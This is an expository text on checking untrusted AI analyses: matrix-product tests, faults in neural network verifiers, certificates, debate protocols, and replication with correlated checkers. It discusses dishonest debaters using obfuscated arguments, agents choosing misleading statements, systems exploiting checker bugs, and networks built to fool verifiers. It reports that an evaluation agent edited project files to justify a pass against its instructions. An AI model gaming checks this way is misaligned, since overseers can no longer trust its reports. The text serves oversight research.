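Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. For example, nobody can find the prime factors of a well-chosen 600-digit number with today's computers, but anyone who is given the factors can confirm them by multiplying.

This asymmetry suggests a way to use analyses that nobody can read. An untrusted agent does the computationally heavy work, and a small checker program tests the result. If the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a false result, it doesn't matter how the agent found the result or whether it tried to mislead anyone. ARC's plan for mechanistic estimates lacks this safeguard, because the estimating algorithm accepts its explanation without checking it. The hard part is putting a claim about a network into a form that a small program can test.

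### Checking a matrix product

Much of a network's calculation consists of multiplying matrices. Suppose an untrusted computer reports that AB = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 10¹² multiplications. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much quicker test. The checker picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, calculates Br, A(Br) and Cr, and checks whether the last two are equal. Each of these three products takes at most 10⁸ multiplications.

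For a small example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the computer reports 51 in place of 50. There are four possible lists r:

| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Agree |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Agree |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Differ |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Differ |

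Half the lists expose the error, and at least half would expose any other. If C is wrong, then D = AB − C has a nonzero entry d, say in column j. The corresponding entry of Dr is d·rⱼ plus terms that don't involve rⱼ. With the other entries of r fixed, changing rⱼ from 0 to 1 changes the total by d, so at most one of the two choices gives zero. A wrong C therefore passes with probability at most 1/2. The probability that it passes twenty checks with fresh lists is at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million. The twenty checks together take less than 1% of the work of multiplying the matrices.

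Checking twenty random entries of C would be far weaker than Freivalds's test. If only one of its 100 million entries were wrong, the chance of finding it would be one in five million. Freivalds's test does better because every entry in a row contributes to a single sum. A reviewer can't combine ten million feature labels this way, so spot checks of labels miss rare errors.

The checker has to pick r after the computer has submitted C. Someone who knew that r would be (1, 1) could report 44 and 49 in the second row, and the two errors would cancel. The arithmetic also has to be exact. Rounding can make A(Br) and Cr differ slightly even when C is right, and a checker that allows for such differences will also accept small errors in C.

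Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh used the test in *Slalom* (2018), a system in which a trusted processor sends a network's matrix multiplications to a faster, untrusted one and checks the results. They first convert the numbers to a fixed precision so that the remaining arithmetic is exact. The test might also strengthen compact proofs. One of Gross and colleagues' shorter proofs gave a weak guarantee because it avoided multiplying four matrices. An untrusted computer could supply the product, and the proof program could test it quickly, though with a tiny chance of error.

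### Faults in neural network verifiers

Anyone can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it. But when the verifier reports that a condition holds, there is no input to try, so a reader has to trust the verifier unless it supplies other evidence.

In the field's annual competition, a tool earns ten points for a right answer and loses 150 for a wrong one, but the organisers generally don't know the right answers (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When tools disagree, the organisers accept that a condition fails only if a tool produces a valid counterexample. A false report that a condition holds therefore earns ten points if no competitor refutes it. The developer of one entry, SobolBox, concedes that its reports that a condition holds are unsound, because they rest on a search of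 sampled inputs. A verifier can also be a large machine-written product itself. The developers of Vibecheck, which came second, created it in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers against known answers. They planted hard-to-find counterexamples by training small networks to give the wrong label at a chosen point and the right label at nearby points where the usual search methods look. They kept only the points that stronger searches also missed, which left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. They also mixed in ordinary cases so developers couldn't assume every condition was false.

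α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou reported that conditions held despite hidden counterexamples. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, in one of their two settings, were wrong about all nine. Both relied on a software library that mishandled layers that average neighbouring values, unless each group of values started where the last one ended. The library's developers have since fixed this. Marabou was wrong about 19 of 20 cases on two vision transformers, for reasons its developers could only guess at. Tests on most of the networks revealed no faults, and PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou made no false reports, though neither could handle the vision transformers.

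The competition adopted a version of these tests in 2025, but *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) states that every case in its version has a counterexample. A developer who knows this can make a tool pass the tests by having it never report that a condition holds. The ordinary cases were meant to prevent this.

Rounding can make a verifier's results false even if its code has no mistakes. Networks often use numbers with about seven significant digits. In that format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier that reasons about exact numbers would conclude that both orders give 1. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) exploited such differences to find inputs that refuted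 a verifier's claims about an existing network, and to construct networks that led a verifier to false results.

A verifier can allow for rounding in its own arithmetic and still be wrong about the network people use, because that network rounds too. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic on the machine running them and change their behaviour. The calculation above could trigger such a change. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the standard file format for networks doesn't specify the order of operations, and that some software chooses a method while the network is running. A proof about the weights in a file therefore doesn't automatically apply to the running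 network.

Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that met the conditions only approximately, so one tool could prove a condition while another refuted a slightly relaxed version of it, and both answers could count as right. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the conditions exactly. If its output meets them only to within 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to penalise a competitor.

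### Certificates and a verified checker

Tests like these can reveal that a verifier makes mistakes, but they can't establish that a particular result is right. For that, a verifier can produce a certificate, a record that lets a simpler program confirm the result. Marabou writes the conditions for a counterexample as equations and limits, and its certificate shows that they can't all be met. When Marabou splits the problem into cases, it records the split in a tree, and each branch ends with a list of weights that combine the equations into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever linear equations and limits have no solution.

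Take the earlier example of a network that outputs y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1, with the claim that y is always positive. A counterexample would need y ≤ 0. If f and g are the outputs of the two ReLUs, a certificate could have two branches:

- **x ≥ 0.** Here g = 0, and the equations are y + f + g − 1.5 = 0 and x − f = 0. With a weight of 1 for each, they add up to y + x + g − 1.5 = 0. But y is at most 0 and x is at most 1, so the left side is at most −0.5 and can't be 0.
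- **x ≤ 0.** Here f = 0, and the equations are y + f + g − 1.5 = 0 and −x − g = 0. They add up to y + f − x − 1.5 = 0, and the left side is again at most −0.5.

The checker confirms that the two branches cover every x, adds the equations using the recorded weights, and confirms that both totals are negative. The check doesn't depend on how Marabou chose the split or found the weights.

Komendantskaya (2025) says in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* that this approach works only if the checker is much simpler than the verifier and there are strong guarantees that the checker's code is correct. Marabou's original checker was simple, but it had no such guarantee because it was an ordinary C++ program that rounded its numbers.

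Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote a new checker in Imandra, a system in which people can both run a program and prove theorems about it. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) describes the first version, which rebuilds Marabou's tree from a file and checks every node with exact arithmetic. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) describes a later version, Imarabou, which has a formally verified core. The verification includes a proof that the checker uses the Farkas lemma correctly. The disadvantage is that exact arithmetic is slower.

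Certificates can also be very large. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) studied networks with 300 ReLUs that help drones avoid collisions. The average certificate contained about 302,000 lists of weights, mostly for intermediate results that Marabou had recorded in case they were needed later. The group's method works backwards from each contradiction and discards results that the contradiction doesn't depend on, as well as results that only make it stronger than necessary. In the example above, the total would still be negative if the limit on x rose from 1 to 1.4, so a result that only lowered the limit from 1.4 to 1 would be unnecessary.

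For the drone networks, this reduced the average certificate to about 53,000 lists and the checking time from 66 seconds to 8. Across six sets of networks, the best version of the method cut certificate size by 37–82% and checking time by 30–88% on average, while the verifier took 7–20% longer. Marabou had previously run out of memory on 57 of the 180 drone problems. With the simplest version of the method, it never ran out of memory, but it timed out on 29 problems. Isac and colleagues measured checking times with Marabou's original checker, so the verified checker may not speed up as much.

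In the worst case, the number of branches still grows exponentially with the number of neurons. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) proposes merging similar neurons into a smaller network that allows for the error this introduces. A certificate would then have one part showing that the condition holds for the smaller network and another showing that it then also holds for the original. Wu and colleagues' proofs about group operations had a similar structure, in which an explanation provided the simpler network. Elboher and colleagues describe their proposal as work in progress and have not yet evaluated it.

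### Checking with less data

A checker sometimes needs less information if it can question the analyst. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff studied this in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020). In their setup, an untrusted prover with plenty of data claims that its rule predicts nearly as well as the best rule of a certain kind. A verifier with less data can easily estimate how often the prover's rule is wrong, but it has a harder time confirming that no other rule of that kind does much better.

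For one class of rules built from d thresholds, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed to find a good rule is roughly proportional to d, while checking one takes roughly √d. If d is a million, finding a rule takes about a million examples and checking it takes about a thousand, ignoring constant factors. For another class, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, but the verifier needs only random examples. They also found a class for which checking takes almost as much data as learning. An agent's claim that no other circuit of 20 heads does better than its own has a similar form, but these theorems don't establish whether that claim would be easy to check.

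### Debate

In debate, a second AI system helps the judge by looking for mistakes. It narrows a dispute over a long calculation to one step, which the judge can test. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

Suppose an agent claims that GPT-2 small's average logit difference over a fixed list of 1,024 sentences is 3.56, so that the total is about 3,645. A challenger disputes this, and the judge doesn't want to run the network 1,024 times. The debate goes as follows:

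1. The agent states separate totals for the first and last 512 sentences, say 1,850 and 1,795. The judge confirms that they add up to 3,645.
2. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of these two must be wrong. The challenger, which has run the network on every sentence, knows that the second total should be 1,330 and disputes it.
3. The agent divides the disputed half into two groups of 256 and states their totals, and the challenger again disputes one of them.
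4. After ten halvings, one sentence remains, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The agent has committed itself to a value of, say, 4.1. The judge runs the network on that sentence and gets 2.2, so the agent loses.

The judge has done ten additions and one run of the network. An honest challenger can always win against a false total, even if only one term is wrong, whereas a judge who checked a single random sentence would have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding that term. A dishonest challenger can't win against an honest agent, because every value it could dispute is right. But the method fails if the agent and challenger cooperate, or if the challenger can't find the error.

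The same procedure works for other long calculations if both sides record their intermediate results. *Verde* (2025), by Arasu Arun and colleagues, applies it to training and running neural networks. When two computers report different results for a training run, the system finds the first training step where they differ, then the first operation within that step, and the judge repeats only that operation. Rounding could produce different results even when both computers follow the procedure correctly, so the team wrote versions of common operations that give identical results on different hardware.

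### What the debate theorems assume

Many questions don't reduce to arithmetic, so the theory also allows the judge to ask for human judgement. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge can settle far harder problems than it could alone. But an honest debater might need an impossibly long calculation to play perfectly.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). They assume that a step-by-step procedure, which may include human judgements, can reach the answer, and that the honest debater has time to carry it out. That debater needs only slightly more time than the procedure takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements needed to settle the debate stays fixed, however long the procedure is. If people's judgements are partly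 random, the theorem also requires that small changes in their probabilities have a limited effect on the outcome. When changing each probability by one percentage point can shift the probability of the outcome by up to K points, the number of judgements needed grows with K².

An AI system may reach a conclusion without following any such procedure. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano described how a dishonest debater could exploit this with an obfuscated argument, which supports a false conclusion with many plausible steps. At least one step is wrong, but neither debater can tell which, even though the honest one may know that the conclusion is false.

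Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with a form of debate described in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to say whether a given probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Under these rules, a prover that can't find the flaw in its own argument also has trouble winning. The researchers prove that the honest side can win with about as much computation as its opponent, provided the argument is stable, meaning that slightly different probabilities wouldn't change the conclusion much.

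Long chains of reasoning often fail this condition. A conclusion that needs 1,000 independent steps is certain if every step is certain, but its probability is only about 37% if each step has a probability of 99.9%. An explanation of a network that depends on a thousand features could have the same weakness.

### Disputes about network internals

Most trials with judges have tested claims about subjects other than neural network computations. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) tested debate on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, had eight language models set one another mathematical problems and look for errors in the answers. A model criticizing an answer had to identify a specific error, such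 as a counterexample to one step, so a judge never had to assess a whole solution. Other models voted on each alleged error, and people settled any vote that wasn't unanimous. An answer with no confirmed error counts as correct, although Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this shows only that it survived scrutiny.

Some claims about network internals can be checked locally in the same way. For example, a critic of the indirect-object circuit could name a set of heads whose removal makes the circuit and the full network behave differently, and a judge could confirm this by running both without those heads. Redwood Research's proposed adversary for causal scrubbing would play a similar role. *Verde* and *Slalom* check only whether a computer calculated activations correctly, not what they represent.

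Other claims are harder to settle. Two debaters could agree on every activation and still disagree about whether a head "signals" a repeated name, because researchers don't agree on what that means. Halving the dispute wouldn't help until the debaters had chosen a test for signalling. The judge could rely on human judgement instead, but the theorems would then guarantee the conclusion only as far as those judgements were reliable.

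### The specification gap

A checker confirms only the formal statement it receives. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, illustrate this with Fermat's last theorem, which says that no natural numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Here the natural numbers start at 1. If the formal version allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a counterexample, and an AI system can produce a valid proof that the formal version is false.

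The gap between what is proved and what people want to know can be just as wide for a claim about a network. Suppose people want to know whether a language model would help someone build a bomb. An agent presents a circuit of 12 attention heads and a valid certificate for the theorem that, for every prompt of up to 50 tokens containing the word "bomb", the circuit on its own gives "Sorry" the highest score as the first token of the answer. The theorem could be true even if the model would help. A user could ask about an "explosive device" or write a longer prompt. The rest of the network could outweigh the circuit. The model could also say "Sorry" and then give the instructions.

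A theorem can even be true because it covers no inputs. If someone mistakenly requires x to be at least 1 and at most 0, no x qualifies, so the theorem has no counterexamples and a verifier would quickly produce a valid certificate. People can guard against this by asking for an example of an input that the theorem covers.

The statement being verified can be hard to read carefully. Cordeiro and colleagues describe a condition about small changes to an image that can be written in one line of mathematics but takes a couple of thousand lines in VNN-LIB, the standard language for verifiers. The writer also has to describe what would break the condition instead of the condition itself, which makes mistakes easier to make. When they wrote in 2025, VNN-LIB couldn't express conditions on a network's hidden neurons or compare two networks. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows several networks,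 so people should be able to state directly that a circuit matches the network it came from. Languages such as Vehicle and CAISAR let people write a short statement that a program translates for the verifier, but people then have to trust the translator too.

An untrusted agent shouldn't choose the statement, since it could pick one that is easy to prove and sounds more important than it is. People should write the statement before the analysis starts and specify the inputs it covers and the error it allows. They also have to check the definitions it uses. Klowden and Tao warn that someone could subtly alter the definitions in a shared mathematical library.

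In engineering, further proofs can sometimes close the gap. Komendantskaya gives the example of a car that follows another moving at constant speed, with a neural network controlling its brakes. If the car approaches the other at relative speed v and brakes at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to avoid a collision. A verifier can try to prove that the network brakes at a rate of at least B whenever the distance is greater than this. A separate proof, from the equations of motion, then shows that the cars won't collide. The result still depends on assumptions about the sensors and the other car, but people can list and test those assumptions. Nobody has comparable equations for predicting from a language model's activations whether it will deceive its users.

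### Who checks the checker

Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, doubt that people can avoid trusting the machines that write long proofs. They write, "Trusting the output entails trusting its generator", and the same problem then arises for any program people use to check the generator.

The quoted sentence is wrong about results with certificates. A reader who checks a Marabou certificate has to trust only the checker and the formal statement, not Marabou. If a fault made Marabou report that a condition holds when a counterexample exists, no weights could produce a valid contradiction in the branch containing the counterexample, so a sound checker would reject the certificate. But the competition's rules don't require a certificate when a tool reports that a condition holds, so people who rely on such a report have to trust the tool.

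Yu and Jia's stronger examples concern the checker itself. In the early 2010s, a bug in Coq's kernel briefly let it accept false theorems. In 1994, a flaw in Intel's Pentium processor caused errors in division. The computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a corrupted compiler, the program that turns code into machine instructions, can sabotage a program whose code is correct. Imarabou has the same problem, because anyone who relies on the proof that it is correct has to trust Imandra.

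People can also verify the kernel itself. In 2006, John Harrison used the proof assistant HOL Light to verify a model of its own kernel. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so Harrison had to add a stronger axiom or verify a weaker version of the logic. Such a proof can reveal programming mistakes, but it relies on assumptions from outside the system.

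The regress therefore never ends in certainty, but a checker can stay small however large the analysis is. Yu and Jia mention a problem in combinatorics whose certificate is about 200 terabytes and takes around two days to check on a computing cluster. The certificate's size increases the computation needed to check it, but not the amount of code that people have to trust. The need to trust processors and compilers isn't specific to machine-written proofs, because people also have to trust them when they run an ablation experiment.

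Years of correctly checking honest mathematicians' proofs don't show how well a checker would handle an analyst that is trying to deceive it. The checker will accept an honest mistake only if the mistake happens to coincide with one of its bugs. But if training rewards an AI system for every certificate the checker accepts, it also rewards the system for finding and exploiting those bugs.

Most explanations of networks have no certificate. Yu and Jia's sentence is nearly true of these, although people can still test an explanation's predictions.

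## Replication and the independence of checkers

When people can't check an analysis line by line, they can ask someone else to repeat it. How much the second analysis proves depends on what the second analyst changes and whether both analysts tend to make the same mistakes.

### Three ways to repeat an analysis

Reproduction means running the same code on the same data to see whether it gives the same numbers. It can reveal missing files, undocumented steps and results that the code never produced, but it repeats every mistake in the code.

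Replication means testing the same claim again with new code, data, models or methods. New code is less likely to contain the same bug, and new data can show that a result held only for the first sample. The most demanding replications compare the conclusions of methods that work differently, which can also show that a result was an artifact of one method. The table applies this to the indirect-object circuit.

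| Kind of repetition | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Run the original code on the original sentences and see whether the circuit again reaches 87% | Missing files, unreported choices, misreported numbers | Faulty code, unrepresentative sentences |
| Replication with new code and data | Write a new patching program and new sentence templates | Faulty code, unrepresentative sentences | Flaws in patching itself |
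| Agreement between methods | Compare the heads that patching finds with the heads whose weights copy names | Flaws in one of the methods | Assumptions that both methods share |

When the second result differs from the first, someone still has to find out why. The second analyst may have made the mistake, or the new data may lie outside the range of inputs that the claim covers.

### Agents that rerun the code

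Repeating an analysis takes so long that reviewers seldom do it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could do it for them. Their system, MechEvalAgent, runs on Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It receives a project's report, code and data, and works through a pass-or-fail checklist covering whether the conclusions match the results, whether someone else can obtain the same results, and whether the findings extend to a new model, new data or a similar task. To check whether the results can be reproduced, the same AI model repeats the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report, so that it can't copy the reported numbers. Another agent then checks whether the old and new numbers agree to within 5%.

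The group tried this on 30 research outputs in mechanistic interpretability. Ten were published projects by people, ten were attempts by an AI agent to repeat a known result, and ten were an agent's investigations of open questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. Human judges completed the same checklist, which took them 2.2 hours per output on average. MechEvalAgent's answers matched theirs over 80% of the time. It found 67 of the 87 faults they found, and reported 51 others. Versions that couldn't run code matched the judges' answers only about 45% of the time.

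Some of the faults would be hard to notice without running the code. One agent reported a score of 0.66 for a circuit that completes acronyms, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. Another agent claimed that its results "strongly supported" the published account of the indirect-object circuit, but its own circuit retained −4.2% of the network's logit difference, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Bai and colleagues suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion. The projects by people had faults too; one lacked the code for two of its reported experiments.

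The evidence for MechEvalAgent's accuracy is limited. The judges were three of the paper's authors, and only one of them judged each output, so nobody knows how often two judges would have agreed. Agreement of 80% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because most answers are passes. The checklist has about 20 questions per output, or roughly 600 in total. If the judges' 87 faults correspond to 87 failed questions, an evaluator that passed everything would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The versions that couldn't run code did worse partly because they failed too many items. The agent's finding 67 of the 87 faults is therefore better evidence than the agreement rate that it can find problems.

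The 51 additional faults are harder to interpret. The judges gave the agent's assessments an average of more than 4.7 out of 5, which suggests that they found most of its reasons convincing. But some disagreements came from different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. The per-project averages in the paper's appendix would also add up to about 137 additional faults rather than 51. The judges found 20 faults that the agent missed. In one case, a report presented a neuron's effect as an average over several tasks when it came from a single task.

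MechEvalAgent also tended to avoid negative verdicts. In early tests it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Stricter instructions mostly stopped it. Bai and colleagues ran every evaluation three times and accepted a pass only if all three runs passed. Repeating the evaluation catches faults that a single run misses by chance, but not those the model misses every time.

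### When the replicator already knows the answer

A replication is weaker evidence if the second analyst has read the first one's conclusions. Tal Haklay and colleagues investigated this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, from March 2026. They had an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 reanalyse six published circuits. For each circuit, the agent received 20 prompts and a list of components, and had to work out what each component does. It proposed several hypotheses, ran experiments such as patching, and used the results to revise them. Over repeated runs it made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 for each analysis of a component. GPT-5 then tried to match the agent's descriptions to the published ones.

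By this measure, the agent appeared competitive with the human researchers. But so did a simpler system, in which the same model received a fixed set of results once and couldn't run its own experiments.

Memory could explain part of this success. When the team asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without letting it run anything, it correctly named the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and the four induction heads, but wrongly listed heads 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate-token heads. During the analysis, Claude never mentioned that it recognised the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms, so a reader of the transcripts would probably not have noticed that memory might be involved. Claude could also make good guesses. In another task, a model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in one of them. Claude said it didn't know the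 published circuit for this task, but it described a mechanism broadly similar to that circuit.

To separate memory from evidence, the team corrupted the results of the agent's experiments. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself:

(1 − α) · original result + α · shuffled result

Claude's descriptions got much worse once the noise level α rose above 0.7. Noise shouldn't affect an agent that is only reciting what it remembers, so memory alone can't explain Claude's performance. Below 0.7 the noise had little effect, which could happen with or without memory. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the right name. With α at 0.5, the right name still gets 45%, and a random word gets another 45%. The random word changes from prompt to prompt, so an agent could recover the pattern without remembering anything. But an agent that remembered the answer could also use it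 to choose between the two words.

Even a perfect match with a published explanation wouldn't show that the explanation is right. Earlier researchers had labelled head 2.6 of the model Pythia-160M a "previous-token" head, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently support this. In the team's check of 150 general texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. The published account of the box task lists 40 heads that are supposed to fetch the right object, but in 500 examples, 28 of those heads attended most to the right object less than half the time. If an agent had described these heads accurately, the comparison with the published labels could have counted its answers as wrong.

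### Comparing heads by swapping their weights

Haklay and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that doesn't use published explanations. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the network's output. The team made two exchanges for each pair of heads, one of the weights that determine where a head attends and one of the weights that determine what it writes. After each exchange, they measured the change in next-token probabilities using the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 if nothing changes. The distance between two heads is the average of the two measurements.

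An explanation usually sorts a circuit's heads into groups with the same function. To score a grouping, the team compared each head's average distance to the rest of its own group, a, with its average distance to the nearest other group, b. The head's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 0.2 and b is 0.3, the score is 0.33. A score near 1 means the head clearly belongs in its group, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The table gives the average scores over all heads for five of the six tasks.

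| Task and model | Random groups | Published groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run | Single-pass system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Colours of objects, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
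| Objects in boxes, Llama 7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 |

The published groups scored higher than random ones on every task, which is some evidence that the measure tracks function. The agent's groups usually scored between the two, though those from its best run sometimes scored higher than the published groups. Higher-scoring groups also tended to match the published ones better, except for the indirect-object task on Pythia.

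A good score supports the grouping but not the description, because an agent could correctly group three heads and then give a false account of what they do. A poor score is also inconclusive. Two heads can do the same job while reading and writing information in different directions, and swapping their weights would then disrupt the network.

Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so these success rates are probably out of date. Memorization may be a bigger problem now, since newer models could have been trained on more text about the same few circuits.

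### Training again from a different seed

Feature dictionaries differ even when the same team repeats the same procedure. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B. They changed only the random seed, which sets an autoencoder's starting weights, and only about 30% of the features appeared in more than one run. Xiangchen Song and colleagues reported a more encouraging result the same year. When they matched each feature with a counterpart in another dictionary, the average similarity for one design was 0.80, where 1 means that the two directions are identical. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the average can be fairly high even if many pairs are too different to count as the same feature.

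Low agreement between dictionaries refutes the claim that one of them is the complete list of a network's features, but it doesn't refute claims about individual features. Suppose a network has 400,000 features and each run finds 120,000 of them at random. Two dictionaries would share only about 30% of their entries even if every entry were real. One run might also find a single feature for punctuation where another finds separate ones for commas and full stops. To find out whether a particular feature is real, a researcher still has to test its predictions and its effect on the output.

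Variation between runs most weakens claims that something is absent. If each run has a 30% chance of finding a feature, a researcher who searches one run's dictionary will miss it 70% of the time. Five independent runs would reduce this to about 17%. But if a feature is too rare for that kind of autoencoder to find, as most of the rare directions were in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, all five runs will miss it. Because the runs share a method, a feature that appears in all of them might also reflect a bias of that method.

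Researchers can also test whether a finding replicates by retraining the network from a different random seed. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently fired on the same inputs. If a label fits a neuron in one model but none in the others, it may still be right about the first model, so the failed replication counts only against a claim about GPT-2 models in general.

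### When two checkers miss the same error

Checkers are independent if one checker's mistakes don't make another's more likely. (This is different from the independence that mechanistic estimates presume between quantities inside a network.) Suppose each of two checkers misses an error with probability p. Let X be 1 if the first checker misses it and 0 if not, and define Y in the same way for the second. Both have an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p). If the correlation between them is ρ, their covariance is ρp(1 − p). This covariance is also the probability that both miss the error minus p², so

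P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

The table shows the results for two checkers that each miss 10% of errors.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss | Second misses if the first has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

With a correlation of ρ = 0.5 between the checkers' misses, adding a second checker reduces the share of errors missed from 10% to 5.5%. If their misses were independent, the share would fall to 1%.

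Two checkers can have correlated misses even if they have never been in contact, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that 10% of errors are hard, and each checker misses 55% of these but only 5% of the rest. Each checker then misses 10% of errors overall. Both miss 30.25% of the hard errors and 0.25% of the easy ones, or 3.25% of all errors. Their misses therefore have a correlation of 0.25, although they are unrelated within each kind of error.

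### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem in the 1970s, when researchers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program to the same specification and the versions vote on each output. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one. The method assumes that programs written by separate teams fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Programmers at two universities worked separately from the same specification to write 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test inputs. The versions were individually very reliable, but at least two of them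 failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independence would predict far fewer joint failures, and the researchers rejected the assumption at the 99% confidence level.

In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) found that although the programmers hadn't copied from one another, some had made equivalent mistakes in the difficult parts of the problem. In other cases, different mistakes caused failures on the same unusual inputs. The researchers concluded that minor differences in the programmers' working environment would do little to prevent such failures.

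Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misrepresented it, and stressed that they had examined only whether failures are independent. Voting can still help when failures aren't independent. In the table above, for example, the second checker caught almost half of the errors that the first missed.

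People are most tempted to assume that programs fail independently when the programs almost never fail, which is also when the assumption is hardest to test. Confirming it would take an impractical number of test runs, as would confirming ARC's estimates of rare events. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that engineers can't treat independence as an axiom for programs that have to be extremely reliable.

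Cost used to limit N-version programming, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and that people are experimenting with many versions again. It is just as easy to have many models check an explanation, but these models may have more in common than Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

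### Shared errors among language models

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how often language models make the same mistakes. The studies used tasks such as multiple-choice questions, so their numbers may not apply to checks of interpretability claims.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with an expected 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found an average of 87%. A majority vote among 15 models was 84.3% accurate, while the best single model was 90.5% accurate. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority vote often missed a right answer that some model had given.

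A single plausible wrong answer can account for part of this agreement, even among models that have nothing else in common. The formula for two checkers doesn't depend on the cause of the correlation, so a second checker adds little when a false explanation is plausible enough to mislead every model.

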